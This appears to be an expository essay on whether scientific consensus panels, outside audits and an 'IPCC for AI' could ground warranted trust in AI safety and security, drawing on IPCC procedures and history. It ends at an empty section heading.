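# Trust in AI through scientific consensus on safety and security: proposed mechanisms and their track record

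## What would it mean to trust AI on the strength of scientific agreement?

Scientific consensus is broad, though not necessarily unanimous, agreement among the relevant experts on a stated claim. Few people could check for themselves what a given dose of radiation does to the body, so they rely on what scientists agree on. Governments and researchers hope that something similar can work for advanced artificial intelligence (AI), and in August 2025 the United Nations created a scientific panel to report on the technology every year. Experts would state what the evidence shows about the safety of AI systems (harm from their own failures or behaviour) and their security (attack, theft and misuse by people). Officials and the public would then decide whether to trust the systems based on what the experts had agreed.

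The need arises because outsiders cannot fully inspect frontier models, the general-purpose AI models that are among the most capable at a given time. Anyone can put questions to a publicly released model, but the company that built it decides who sees the training data, internal test results and unreleased versions. Much of the evidence about whether the model is safe therefore comes from the firm that sells it. *Closing the AI Trust Gap* (2026), which argues for independent certification, treats a developer's internal governance as necessary but fragile, and unable on its own to give outsiders a reliable signal that a system deserves trust. Older scientific panels do not offer a ready answer either. *Foundations of Scientific Consensus for International Cooperation* (Velasco, Fournier-Tombs and colleagues, 2025) points out that they dealt mainly with academic and public-sector science and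 never fully faced a field in which private firms hold so much of the knowledge.

### Trust in what, and on what grounds?

A survey can establish how many people say they trust AI, but this reported trust may be high for a bad system and low for a good one. Warranted trust matches how reliable the trusted system or institution is. *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction* (2023) uses a stricter definition, under which the system's trustworthiness must also cause the trust. Someone who relies on a sound medical chatbot because of its friendly manner trusts it to the right degree by luck, and would go on trusting it after an update made it worse. Any scheme for earning trust can therefore be tested by asking whether people would have trusted the system less if it had been less reliable.

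Jacovi, Miller and colleagues (2020) argue in *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* that a person can trust an AI model only when something is at risk, and that this trust is always in a "contract", a particular behaviour the person expects from the model. In their example of a model that scores credit applicants, the loan officer fears a default and the applicant fears an undeserved refusal. Both may trust the model, but for different things, and one may be right to trust it while the other is wrong. Trust also depends on the setting, since a model that classifies medical samples well when they resemble its training data may do badly on unusual ones. On this view, "experts agree that the model is safe" is hardly a claim until someone specifies which harm it is safe from, for whom and in what use.

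Trust in a system's competence, in technology companies, in regulators and in scientific experts "are not interchangeable", according to *Conditional Values* (2026), a study of the foundations of public attitudes to AI. People who trust their institutions may sometimes come to trust the AI those institutions oversee. But the same study raises the opposite possibility, that people welcome AI because they think existing institutions are corrupt or biased and imagine a machine would be less so. *The Many Facets of Trust in AI* (2022) likewise denies that trust in AI simply stands in for trust in its makers, but grants that it partly depends on them, and that people who lose faith in an algorithm may lose faith in the organisation behind it. A scientific panel can therefore win respect for itself without making anyone trust an AI company, which is the right result if the evidence about that company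 is poor.

### Reviewing, testing, auditing and ruling

Talk of "checking" AI runs together four activities that answer different questions.

A scientific assessment is a structured review in which appointed experts judge what existing research shows, for use by decision-makers. The experts usually do not run studies themselves. An evaluation is a test of what a particular AI system can do or tends to do. An audit is an outside check of a developer's systems, practices or claims against a stated standard, and it may rely on documents and interviews as much as on the model. Rule-making settles what developers must do and what happens if they fail to do it. It involves choosing how much risk to accept and who should bear it, and experiments cannot settle that choice.

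Confusing them leads to misplaced trust. A panel that has reviewed the literature on cyberattacks has not necessarily tested the model released last week. A model can do well in an evaluation even if its developer has neglected to protect it against theft, and a developer can pass an audit because the standard was weak. Velasco and colleagues also argue for keeping assessment separate from rule-making, as the United Nations committee on atomic radiation has done since its founding in 1955. The committee evaluates radiation exposures and their effects, and leaves standards to other bodies such as the International Atomic Energy Agency. Velasco and colleagues think this insulates the scientists from political pressure, but it also means the committee must rely on others to act on its findings.

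### The chain from evidence to action

Trusting AI on the strength of scientific agreement depends on five conditions. When a panel reports that experts agree on some claim about AI risk, the evidence must be sound, and the experts must have summarised it honestly, including their disagreements. Outsiders must be able to see that the experts are independent of those with a stake in the answer. The audience must believe the report, and somebody must act on it. There are known cases where each of these conditions has failed.

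*The Singapore Consensus* (2025), a statement of research priorities for AI safety that drew on a conference of more than 100 participants, says that standard tests of AI systems often miss the complexity of real use. It cites work in which evaluations of AI systems' values gave very different results depending on simple features of the experimental design. The statement says such tests lack validity, which is how well a test measures what it claims to measure. It also warns that developers may game tests that do not stay secure. Outside auditors could help, but they need deep access to the model, and developers want to protect their intellectual property, so the statement calls for secure infrastructure that would allow both. A scientific panel that relies on invalid tests will pass on their faults with added authority, even if it summarises the tests honestly.

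Honest synthesis is hard because experts have reasons to appear united. In 1956 the US National Academy of Sciences published a report on the biological effects of atomic radiation, which leading geneticists had drafted as a consensus statement. The report hid major disagreements among them about what range of exposure was safe. The philosopher Boaz Miller, in *When is consensus knowledge based?*, relates two motives that John Beatty found for the concealment. The geneticists worried that physicists would take over the subject if they saw geneticists disagree, and they believed that the public could not cope with scientific uncertainty. Neither motive is specific to radiation, and AI researchers who fear that visible disagreement will give politicians an excuse to delay or panic face the same temptation to hide it.

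Independence matters because experts' interests can bias their findings. In *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?* (2001), the philosopher Alvin Goldman cites a comparison of published studies of new cancer drugs. It found unfavourable conclusions in 38% of the studies sponsored by nonprofit organisations and 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. The companies may also have picked better drugs to study, so bias may not explain the whole gap. A layperson who cannot judge the chemistry can still find out who paid for a study, which is why independence has to be visible. An expert with a concealed conflict of interest (a financial, professional or personal stake that could bias judgement) gets trust that the evidence does not justify, and an honest expert who cannot show independence may get none.

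Even a sound and independent report may fail to persuade. Decades of research converged on the finding that approved genetically modified crops posed no greater health risk than conventional ones, and Velasco and colleagues note that this happened amid intense public controversy. *The Sanction of Authority* (2021) gives a reason to expect similar trouble with AI. Most people are subject to AI that others have chosen, rather than choosing a product and weighing its test results themselves, and they relate to AI as a kind of institution. On this argument, public trust will come only from a system of regulation that offers some guarantee of protection, and even a well-founded scientific consensus would be at most one input to that system.

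Finally, governments may read a report and decline to act. More than 400 experts took part in an international assessment of agricultural science between 2005 and 2008, but the United States, Canada and Australia were among the countries that rejected the result.

### When agreement is itself evidence

The chain assumes that expert agreement is evidence that a claim is true. One argument for this comes from the jury theorems of the Marquis de Condorcet, the eighteenth-century mathematician. Roughly, if the members of a group judge independently, and each is more likely than not to be right, then a majority of a large enough group will almost certainly be right. But as Miller observes in the survey *The Social Epistemology of Consensus and Dissent*, it is hard to know when both conditions hold in practice. Scientists in one field have read the same papers and often had the same teachers, so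 their judgments may not be independent.

Goldman shows exactly what the lack of independence costs. Let H be some claim, and suppose that expert X believes it. How far this should move a layperson depends on a ratio: the probability that X would believe H if H were true, divided by the probability that X would believe H if H were false. Now a second expert, Y, agrees. The layperson should multiply the first ratio by another:

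P(Y believes H, given that X does and H is true) ÷ P(Y believes H, given that X does and H is false)

If Y would follow X equally often whether X is right or wrong, the second ratio is 1 and Y's agreement adds nothing. This is true of a disciple who always copies the master, and also of one who copies four times in five whether or not the master is right. Y's agreement carries weight only to the extent that Y would have caught X's mistake. In a hypothetical example, X's ratio is 4, so a layperson who began at even odds is now 80% confident. If Y merely follows X, confidence stays at 80%. But if Y would agree 90% of the time when X is right and only 30% of the time when X is wrong, Y's ratio is 3, the product is 12, and confidence rises to about 92%.

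*When experts disagree* (2006), a reply to Goldman, argues that the principle is not true in general and that the formal argument for it rests on an illegitimate assumption. The philosopher Jennifer Lackey raises a related objection, that a person may check that a source is reliable before copying it, in which case the copying gives an onlooker some evidence. Zach Barnett, in *Belief Dependence*, accepts this point but responds with a case about determining the sex of chickens. Dawn judges by the bird's head movements, while millions of other people judge by its strut. Each method is right 90% of the time, nobody ever misapplies either, and the methods disagree about one particular chicken. The millions are competent and rational, and none of them copied anyone, yet an onlooker who knows all this should be no more confident in their answer than in Dawn's, because after hearing one of them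 the onlooker could predict what the rest would say.

Barnett's reply seems right, and it applies to AI with little change. A hundred scientists who base their opinion of a model on the same developer's test results are in the same position as a hundred people watching the strut.

### How many independent experts is a panel worth?

For numerical claims, such as the probability of an accident, we can calculate how much information is lost when sources depend on one another. Clemen and Winkler (1985) proved in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* that a set of dependent sources is equivalent to a smaller number of independent ones, often a remarkably small number.

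Let n experts each estimate a quantity. Each estimate equals the truth plus an error, which averages zero and has variance σ². Let ρ be the correlation between the errors of any two experts: 0 if their mistakes have nothing to do with each other, 1 if they always make the same mistake. The variance of a sum is the sum of all the variances and covariances. There are n variances of σ² and n(n − 1) covariances of ρσ², and averaging divides the total by n², so the variance of the average estimate is

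σ²[1 + (n − 1)ρ] ÷ n

With m fully independent experts it would be σ² ÷ m. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of independent experts:

m = n ÷ [1 + (n − 1)ρ]

If ρ is 0.3, a figure chosen for illustration, forty experts count as 40 ÷ 12.7, or about 3.1 independent ones. A hundred count as 100 ÷ 30.7, or about 3.3, so the extra sixty add almost nothing. However many more join, the number never exceeds 1 ÷ ρ, which here is 3.33.

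Lowering the correlation raises the effective number of experts considerably. If ρ falls to 0.1, the same forty experts count as about 8.2 independent ones. Ten experts, five from each of two fields, count as about 4.5 if the correlation is 0.3 inside each field and zero between them, which is more than the hundred from a single field.

The figure of 0.3 is not a measurement. *Why Are Experts Correlated?* (Broomell and Budescu, 2009) collects correlations from earlier studies, which range from 0.60 among *Time* magazine staff forecasting its advertising pages to 0.97 in sports forecasting. These figures can't be used directly in the formula because they measure the correlation between experts' judgements, whereas ρ is the correlation between their errors. Good judges agree partly because they are all close to the truth. In the paper's model, a central factor in how strongly experts' judgements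 correlate is the correlation among the pieces of information they see. If this is right, a panel on AI gains more from a new source of evidence, such as tests that the developer did not run, than from more experts reading the same evidence.

The formula assumes that all the experts are equally accurate, that every pair has the same correlation, and that the group's view is a plain average. A real panel will not meet these assumptions exactly. The most doubtful assumption is that errors average zero. If the whole field is biased in the same direction, say because everyone relies on tests that understate a danger, no amount of averaging will remove the bias, and the true position is worse than the formula suggests. This happened in medicine, where for about thirty years from the mid-1950s the consensus was that excess acid caused peptic ulcers, when the cause was a bacterium. Miller traces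 the error to several separate influences that happened to favor the acid theory: a prominent scientist's apparent refutation of the bacterial theory, the plausible belief that nothing could live in the stomach's acid, and drug companies that earned more from continuous treatment than from a single cure.

Miller sets three conditions for treating a consensus as a sign of knowledge. The experts must share standards of evidence, so that they mean the same thing when they agree; several kinds of evidence must appear to support the same conclusion; and the experts must differ in background and interests. Miller illustrates the need for the third condition with an imagined consensus that passive smoking does not raise the risk of lung cancer. Several kinds of study support it, but the conclusion is suspect because tobacco companies turn out to have funded them all. The philosopher Jacob Stegenga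 replies that stricter methods for weighing evidence can serve the same purpose as diversity among experts, and that too much diversity may interfere with those methods. For AI, Miller has the stronger case, because strict methods are of limited help to a panel when interested parties have decided which results it sees.

Panel members also discuss the question with each other, which the formula leaves out. By Miller's account, the evidence on whether this helps is mixed. Jürgen Habermas cites psychological studies in which open discussion brought groups closer to the truth, while Cass Sunstein and Miriam Solomon cite others in which it drove them to extremes. Sunstein and Solomon prefer combining judgements formed separately, which for a scientific panel would mean recording each member's view before the first meeting.

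## Which mechanisms have been proposed, and how is each supposed to earn trust?

Most designs for a scientific panel on AI start from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate science. Scientists write its reports from published research. Governments then review the summary with them line by line, and each sentence stays in only if everyone accepts it. People who call for an "IPCC for AI" often want only part of this arrangement. Some would leave the governments out, while others think no one would act on the reports without the governments' involvement.

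### Scientists at arm's length from governments

In October 2023, shortly before the first international summit on AI safety, DeepMind co-founder Mustafa Suleyman and former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt called for an International Panel on AI Safety. Their article, *We need an AI equivalent of the IPCC*, argued that politicians had to understand AI before they could regulate it well. The panel would tell them which models existed, what the models could do, who was using them and how they might develop over the next three years. Suleyman and Schmidt expected people to trust the panel because it would do no primary research and propose no policies, which they thought would spare it the conflicts of interest of a more active body. Computer scientists would run it, rather than diplomats or political appointees. The article did not mention the step in the IPCC's process in which governments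 approve the text.

Eight days later, *Proposal for an International Panel on Artificial Intelligence (AI) Safety (IPAIS)* (Suleyman, Cuéllar and colleagues, 2023) set out principles for a panel that would draw experts from around the world, hold no regulatory power and have stable funding. It would also protect companies' intellectual property so that they would be comfortable sharing detailed information. This last principle responds to the fact that companies hold much of the evidence, but a panel that relies on voluntary disclosure must keep them willing to disclose, and readers cannot check findings that rest on confidential data. Two of the seven authors, Suleyman and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, ran AI companies at the time. That does not make the design wrong, but a layperson could judge the panel's independence only by its funding and governance, which the proposal left for later discussion.

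In *International Institutions for Advanced AI*, Ho, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) had described a similar body that July, an intergovernmental Commission on Frontier AI. They reasoned that disagreement among experts holds back collective action, and that some dangers may require countries to act before any harm occurs. An internationally representative group of experts could give governments a common account of what to prepare for.

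They were less confident that there was enough science to assess. By their count, a recent IPCC assessment had 234 authors and drew on 14,000 papers, whereas there was little research on the risks of advanced AI. The Commission might have to help build the field by holding conferences, publishing research agendas and agreeing on basic concepts. Politics would also have more room to influence its work if governments nominated the experts, as they do for the IPCC, because AI has no established discipline like climate science that can resist political interests. Ho and colleagues concluded that a Commission might fail to build consensus, especially if it aimed at broad political representation, and that smaller, less official advisory panels might better suit a fast-moving technology.

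### Bringing governments in

Pouget, Dennis and colleagues (2024) argued in *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks* that no single body could do the job, because the tasks involved conflict with one another. Including many countries builds political support but slows the work. Relying on peer-reviewed research keeps standards high but excludes the newest company data. A report limited to the dangers of advanced AI would frustrate countries that worry more about missing the economic benefits, while a broader report would give governments more to disagree about.

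They therefore proposed two reports. Governments and scientists would produce one together at the UN, over several years, covering benefits as well as risks. Pouget and colleagues thought the negotiation itself would be valuable, since the officials who took part would carry its results into national policy and other international talks. Independent academics would write the other report at least once a year, on the risks of advanced AI alone. Governments might endorse its questions but would not control its answers, so the academics could include forecasts and scenarios, the material that governments would be most likely to politicise.

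The independent report would need a host outside the UN, and Pouget and colleagues found no ideal one. The network of AI safety institutes (government bodies that test advanced AI and research its risks) had close contact with the technology but represented few countries. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of 38 mostly wealthy states, had long experience with yearly expert reports but was unlikely to admit China as an equal partner. The International Science Council, a non-governmental federation of scientific bodies, scored best on independence, but its funding often came one project at a time. If the world could have only one report, Pouget and colleagues thought a UN-led report would be the most viable.

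By 2025, UN member states were negotiating a scientific panel on AI that a UN advisory body had recommended (Global Observatory, *Four Ways the International Scientific Panel on AI Should Approach AI Risk*, 2025). In *AIGI Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI*, Morse, Trager and Lall (2025) proposed a design meant to give the panel both political backing and scientific independence. A committee of 15 to 20 experts with no current ties to industry or government would write a yearly report. A council of 40 elected member states would approve the experts and then the report. Any state on the council could record its dissent in a footnote, but changing the experts' wording would take a two-thirds majority.

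In a council of 40, two-thirds means 27 votes. A lone objector gets only a footnote, whereas under a consensus rule one government can hold up a sentence. But 27 governments acting together could rewrite a finding against the experts' wishes. Ho and colleagues note that any amendment at the IPCC must be consistent with the underlying scientific report, but Morse and colleagues include no such rule. The report as a whole also needs a two-thirds vote, so 14 governments could block it. Four working groups of specialists would publish their own half-yearly reports without needing the council's approval. This is a partial safeguard, because anyone could compare these reports with the final text and see what the governments had changed.

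### Consensus from the researchers themselves

A report that reviews research can show where experts already agree, but it may do little to resolve their disagreements. Bommasani (2025), in *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy*, calls resolving them "consensus formation" and proposes that NeurIPS lead it. NeurIPS is the largest gathering in AI research, with more than 16,000 attendees in 2024. Under this proposal, researchers will accept the process if the participants are scientists and any scientist can easily join. Outsiders will then accept the result if they can see that it reflects evidence and that nobody coerced the participants.

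Bommasani suggests trials that need few resources: a standing working group, a special track for papers, and public debates with surveys of the researchers before and after. The first survey would record opinions before discussion could sway them. The suggested topics are fairly narrow. For example, European law requires some developers to run state-of-the-art evaluations, and researchers could try to agree on which evaluations qualify. They could also try to agree on whether the computing power used to train a model indicates its danger well enough to decide which models a law should cover.

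Bommasani answers the objection that AI researchers disagree too much by arguing that climate scientists also disagreed fiercely at first, and that people who disagree about the size of a risk may still agree on how to measure it. The second argument is stronger because it does not depend on AI science maturing as climate science did.

The difficulty is that NeurIPS depends on AI companies for many of its attendees, some of its leaders and much of its funding. Bommasani thinks it can manage this as it manages conflicts of interest in peer review. But peer review relies on passing the paper to a reviewer without a conflict, which has no equivalent when the conference as a whole depends on the industry.

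### The designs side by side

The table sets out what each proposal settles and what it leaves open.

| Proposal | Who appoints the experts | Who approves the text | What evidence counts | How often | Who pays | Policy recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suleyman and colleagues: International Panel on AI Safety | Left open | Left open, but scientists lead | Public information and data that companies share | "Regularly" | Left open | No |
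| Ho and colleagues: Commission on Frontier AI | Left open; governments nominate if it copies the IPCC | Left open; line-by-line approval is one option | Existing research, and new work the Commission encourages | Left open | Left open | Suggests the IPCC's rule against prescribing policy |
| Pouget and colleagues: UN report | Left open | Governments and scientists together | Left open; the independent report would be one source | Every few years | Left open | No |
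| Pouget and colleagues: independent report | Left open | Independent academics | Published work, reviewed or not, and vetted company data | At least yearly | A permanent host with long-term funds | No |
| Morse and colleagues: UN panel with a state council | UN Secretary-General proposes, council approves | Council, by two-thirds | Existing research and assessments, with advice from industry and civil society | Yearly, with half-yearly working-group reports | Left open | Not addressed |
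| Bommasani: NeurIPS | The conference | Left open, but no role for governments | Research papers, debates and surveys of researchers | Yearly | Left open | Not ruled out; focus on technical questions |

The column on payment is nearly empty, which is a serious gap for bodies that must show their independence.

AI differs from climate most in where the evidence comes from. The IPCC relies mainly on public and academic research. But in 2023 industry produced 51 notable AI models and universities 15, according to *How the global community can come together to understand AI’s risks*, an essay on the OECD's AI site, and by 2022 more than 70% of people with new AI doctorates were going into industry. A panel that read only academic papers would miss much of the relevant evidence. Pouget and colleagues suggest that trusted intermediaries, perhaps the AI safety institutes, could collect company data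 and remove sensitive details before passing it on. Supporters of a Global AI Observatory, a proposal published by MIT Sloan, would start with a standard international database of AI incidents. The database would give a panel evidence from real use to compare with the developers' own tests, though it would not produce a consensus.

A yearly report is quick by the standards of such bodies but may still be too slow. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) describes a workshop where 22 experts discussed how to estimate the risks of advanced AI. They generally agreed that estimates should be updated when the evidence changes, not only on a fixed schedule, for instance after a much more capable model is released or a new kind of attack is discovered. None of the designs in the table includes a trigger for such updates, although the working groups that Morse and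 colleagues propose could issue special reports between the regular ones.

### What government approval buys, and what it costs

A government cannot easily dispute a sentence about risk that it has already approved. Bommasani notes that governments are not supposed to reopen an approved IPCC summary during UN climate negotiations. Approval also makes officials read the report closely and gives them some ownership of it, but it lets them soften anything that embarrasses them. Negotiating the text takes a long time, and a full IPCC assessment typically takes five to seven years.

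Independent scientists can publish sooner and more bluntly, but officials find a report easier to ignore when they had no part in it. In *The Science of AI Is Too Important to Be Left to the Scientists*, Pouget warned that scientific independence is often "a recipe for political irrelevance". Panels in other fields face the same problem. In *Understanding Lessons from the IPCC to Inform the AMR Panel*, Hughes, Beynon and McDonnell studied the climate panel to inform a planned panel on drug-resistant infections. They recommended settling early how to get governments to act on the findings and how to let poorer countries participate meaningfully.

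The participants in the risk workshop saw the appeal of the IPCC model, in which separate teams build their own climate models and one body combines the results. They wanted roughly the same arrangement for AI risk. But they also thought that the need for consensus had made the IPCC vulnerable to pressure from governments with an interest in low estimates, and that its reports had historically understated how fast the climate would change. Jackson and colleagues expect an AI panel to face similar pressure, since the leading developers have strong commercial and geopolitical reasons to give low estimates of their systems' risks. A smaller, more specialised body might work better, but might struggle to win trust or get the information it needs. They recommend asking which arrangement suits which decision, and do not pick a single best one.

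Tech Policy Press' *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report* distinguishes between independence from states and independence from industry, and an arrangement that secures one may weaken the other. A body without government ties has little leverage over companies that would rather not share their data, a doubt Pouget and colleagues raise about the International Science Council. When UN members negotiated their panel, they agreed to keep technology companies at a distance but disagreed about the role of governments. Tony Oweke, who had represented a bloc of 134 developing countries in UN negotiations on AI, reports in *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* that developing countries wanted governments to have some say in running the panel and nominating experts, while richer countries opposed any channel for government influence.

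Splitting the work into two reports, as Pouget and colleagues suggest, looks like the best of these answers, because neither report would have to be both a frank assessment and a political agreement. However, Bommasani notes that parallel efforts can fragment the single shared view that consensus is meant to produce. If the independent report described a danger as serious and the negotiated UN report described it as uncertain, each government could cite whichever it preferred. The public could still see the difference, though, which a single negotiated report would hide.

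### Should there be such a body at all?

In *Creating An IPCC For AI Would Be A Historic Mistake*, the Competitive Enterprise Institute, an American free-market think tank, repeats several criticisms of the climate panel: that its reports emphasize risks and play down good news, that scientists feel pressure to conform, and that governments fill the author teams with like-minded people. The institute also worries that an AI panel might grow into a more powerful body. At the 2023 summit, the British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, had announced that eight companies would let governments supervise tests of their most advanced models before release, and the institute saw this as the foundation for government approval of AI products.

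Jessica Melugin, who directs the institute's technology centre, added in a Fox News piece that letting political representatives shape the final reports politicises the science, and that extreme scenarios had become built into climate projections. In Melugin's view, the result is lost innovation. In CEI's *Ex Google CEO’s Call for UN Organization Focused on Artificial Intelligence*, Melugin argued that global regulation rarely achieves its goals and undervalues progress and human ingenuity. CEI's *Why creating an international body for AI is a bad idea* concludes that markets will handle AI better than state planners.

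The best reply is that governments will make decisions about AI whether or not a panel exists. Without one, they will rely more on what companies tell them and on whoever lobbies hardest. Suleyman and Schmidt presented their panel partly as a guard against over-regulation by politicians who did not understand the technology, an aim the institute shares. A panel without regulatory power also does not lead naturally to product approval, and the testing agreement that alarmed the institute came about without such a panel.

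The charges of groupthink and packed author teams are more serious. They are reasons to open nominations, record each expert's view separately and print dissents, but they do not show that having no assessment would be better. Critics of the IPCC also disagree about which way it errs. The institute thinks it exaggerates the danger, the risk workshop thought it had understated the danger, and Pouget and colleagues mention accusations that it has made overly optimistic predictions for the sake of political compromise. If political editing is the fault, the remedy is a more independent panel.

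This reply doesn't fully answer the objection. A panel that may report only on dangers cannot tell a government whether a restriction would do more good than harm, and it may leave readers more frightened than the evidence justifies. Ireland's representative raised this concern about the interim version of the first international report on advanced AI, recording a dissent that called its general tone "excessively negative". The objection applies most to the panel that Suleyman and colleagues wanted, which would have covered only safety and security. It applies less to a report that also covers benefits, such as the one Pouget and colleagues would assign to the UN.

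### Testing and auditing from outside

All these panels would depend on evidence gathered by others. A second family of mechanisms, outside bodies that test a developer's systems or audit its practices, is meant to supply that evidence. These bodies would earn trust by examining the system themselves, so that the public need not take the developer's word for the result. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviews a proposal in which private auditors would run routine tests that need no more access than an ordinary user has, and public bodies with security clearance would run tests that require a look at the model's inner workings. Independence is as hard to secure for these bodies as for a panel. The experts at the 2026 risk workshop warned that an organisation should not sell services to a developer and later audit it, and *Key Institutional Considerations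 for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) treats separating who pays from who evaluates as a central design problem. Access to the model does not guarantee independence either. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) examines joint tests in which African institutions took part while others set the priorities and designed the framework. It argues that independence depends on who decides what to test and by what methods, and on who runs the test.

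## How does the UN climate panel reach agreement, and did it win trust?

The World Meteorological Organization and the UN Environment Programme set up the IPCC in 1988. Its 195 member governments decide what to assess, and scientists who volunteer their time write the reports. Each assessment has three main volumes, on the physical science of climate change, its impacts, and ways of limiting it. The physical science volume of the sixth assessment, published in August 2021, shows how the process normally works.

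### From outline to final draft

Under the IPCC's procedures (2013), an assessment begins with a scoping meeting that drafts an outline. Governments then agree on the scope, schedule and budget, so politics affects the report before anyone starts writing it. De Pryck reports in *Governmental Approval*, which is based partly on watching the panel's plenary sessions, that governments have sometimes opposed terms such as "fossil fuel" in an outline. Some were oil producers that wanted to draw attention away from the main causes of warming.

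Governments and accredited observer organisations, including universities, then nominate authors. Nominations for the 2021 volume closed on 27 October 2017. The Bureau, a group of experts whom the governments elect to run the assessment, chose the authors in January 2018. It may also choose people nobody nominated. According to the IPCC, the volume had 198 authors and 36 review editors from 64 countries, and 59% of these people came from developed countries.

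Other experts reviewed the authors' first draft, and experts and governments reviewed the second. Climate Service Center Germany (2023) counts 78,007 review comments on the volume, or about 333 for every author and editor. The review editors, who may not write or review the material they oversee, had to make sure the authors considered every substantive comment. Authors must also point out conflicting views that have significant scientific support. Once a report is final, the IPCC posts the drafts, the comments and the authors' replies on its website. Outsiders can therefore see what reviewers objected to in a sentence and how the authors answered, which is better evidence of honest work than the panel's reputation.

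### Line-by-line approval

Governments get their last chance to change the text when their delegates review the Summary for Policymakers, which is about 30 pages long. The authors sit on a podium, the text appears on a screen, and delegates go through it sentence by sentence, usually for a week. Hughes (2024) recounts in *The Politics of Approval* that at an early session the scientist in charge arrived with a 40-page draft and delegates fought over every line. That draft became a separate technical summary, which the scientists write themselves, and the governments received a shorter text.

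When delegates object to a sentence, the authors suggest other wording. If a few delegates are still unhappy, they talk it over with the authors in a "huddle" at the back of the room. Bigger disputes go to a contact group with one chair from a developed country and one from a developing country. Silence in the main hall counts as agreement. If delegates still can't agree, the dissenters can have their view recorded, or the governments can agree to delete the passage.

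De Pryck notes that governments can hardly change a statement without its authors' consent, because the panel would face severe criticism. The philosopher John Broome, an author of the fifth assessment, recalled that governments came close to deleting a paragraph on climate justice but became more cooperative when the authors threatened to resign.

Governments accept the underlying chapters as a whole, without negotiating their wording. However, the rules allow an accepted chapter to be changed to match the approved summary, as long as the authors list the changes. This is odd, because a summary should follow the evidence.

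Some countries also have more influence than others. Hughes found that the United States, Germany and Britain supplied 34% of the people who drafted the summaries in the fifth and sixth assessments. Delegates often receive the final draft a day or even an hour before the session. A government without specialists at home to study it can then offer only general comments.

### What "likely" means

IPCC authors rate their confidence in a finding from very low to very high. The rating depends on the type, amount, quality and consistency of the evidence, and on how far the evidence and the experts agree. Confidence is highest when the evidence is robust and agreement is high. When authors can also estimate a probability, they use a likelihood term with a fixed meaning.

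| Term | Probability |
|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99–100% |
| Extremely likely | 95–100% |
| Very likely | 90–100% |
| Likely | 66–100% |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% |

The 2021 volume's estimate of human-caused warming shows how the system works. The world was about 1.06°C warmer in 2010–2019 than in 1850–1900. To find the human share, researchers compare the observed warming with climate simulations of the separate effects of human and natural influences. The volume uses three such studies, each of which gave a range with a 90% chance of containing the true figure. Its own range, 0.8 to 1.3°C, is wide enough to cover all three. The volume still rates that range only "likely", meaning a probability of at least 66%, to allow for errors that the studies' own statistics did not capture. This caution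 is a practical way to handle sources that are not independent, since the three studies rely on similar models and temperature records.

The best estimate of the human contribution was 1.07°C, essentially all of the warming. Natural influences such as volcanoes and the sun had likely changed the temperature by no more than 0.1°C in either direction. The governments approved a summary that called human influence on the warming "unequivocal", without giving a probability. In 2001, the panel had judged humans "likely" to be the main cause of recent warming. It raised that to "very likely" in 2007 and "extremely likely" in 2013.

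*The Interpretation of IPCC Probabilistic Statements around the World* (Budescu, Por and colleagues, 2014) found that laypeople in 24 countries read the probability terms in IPCC sentences as closer to 50% than the IPCC intended. Printing the numbers next to the terms reduced the error.

### The glaciers that were to vanish by 2035

In 2007 the IPCC's volume on impacts stated that the Himalayan glaciers were very likely to disappear by 2035, or sooner, if the Earth kept warming at its current rate. No scientific study supported the date. It came from a report by the environmental group WWF, which had relied on a magazine article about one glaciologist's remarks. Reviewers questioned the passage before publication, but the authors kept it. In January 2010 the IPCC admitted that the authors had not properly applied its standards of evidence. Governments had never gone through the passage line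 by line, because it was in a chapter and not in the Summary for Policymakers.

After public criticism of this and other mistakes, the UN Secretary-General and the IPCC's chair asked the InterAcademy Council, a body of national science academies, to review the panel's procedures. The council published its report on 31 August 2010, according to Hicks and Ward. The reviewers judged the assessment process successful overall, but found that review editors needed to do more to make sure authors dealt with comments, and that the impacts volume contained some high-confidence statements with little evidence behind them.

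The reforms came fairly quickly. According to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 7–12 April 2014* (2014), governments agreed in October 2010 on how to correct errors and how to handle uncertainty and sources outside scientific journals. In May 2011 they set up an executive committee and adopted a conflict of interest policy, which the panel had lacked for more than two decades.

One bad paragraph in a volume of nearly a thousand pages is weak evidence against the rest. The ignored warnings are more serious, because peer review exists to catch this kind of mistake. Still, outsiders could trace the error because the report cited its source.

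### What governments removed in 2014

The best-documented case of governments cutting material is from April 2014, when 107 governments met in Berlin to approve the summary of the volume on limiting climate change. The draft graphed emissions by region and by countries' income. Negotiations for what became the Paris Agreement were under way, and how countries were grouped affected which of them would be expected to cut emissions. RealClimate (2014), a blog by climate scientists, reported that some governments had the regional breakdown removed because it was not in every country's interest. The IPCC's minutes record Saudi Arabia's reservations about grouping countries by income.

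Written comments on the draft show that both rich and developing countries wanted changes. One comment, in line with developed countries' position, was that the draft left out the effect of Asian coal use on global emissions. China objected that the draft focused on recent totals and neglected historical emissions per person. The disagreement was mostly about which figures to show, and less about whether they were right.

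The graphs stayed in the chapters, and some also in the technical summary. Within a week Stochastic Trend (2014), an economics blog, had published a guide to the deleted figures. The evidence was still public, but governments had removed it from the version that people read. Authors told Hughes that in most cases only reviewers, colleagues and students read a whole chapter. Ottmar Edenhofer, who co-chaired the group behind the volume, wanted scientists to act as mapmakers and politicians as navigators. The Potsdam Institute's *IPCC Co-Chair calls for re-thinking of policy assessments* quotes him as warning that the panel would become less relevant to policy if it could not find a way to present assessments of climate policies in approved summaries.

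De Pryck found that most government comments make a summary clearer, and that some fix statements too theoretical to be useful, so the damage done in Berlin is not typical of every sentence. The damage is greatest where a finding affects how countries would share a burden, and an AI report that compared countries or named companies would run into the same trouble.

### Were the projections right?

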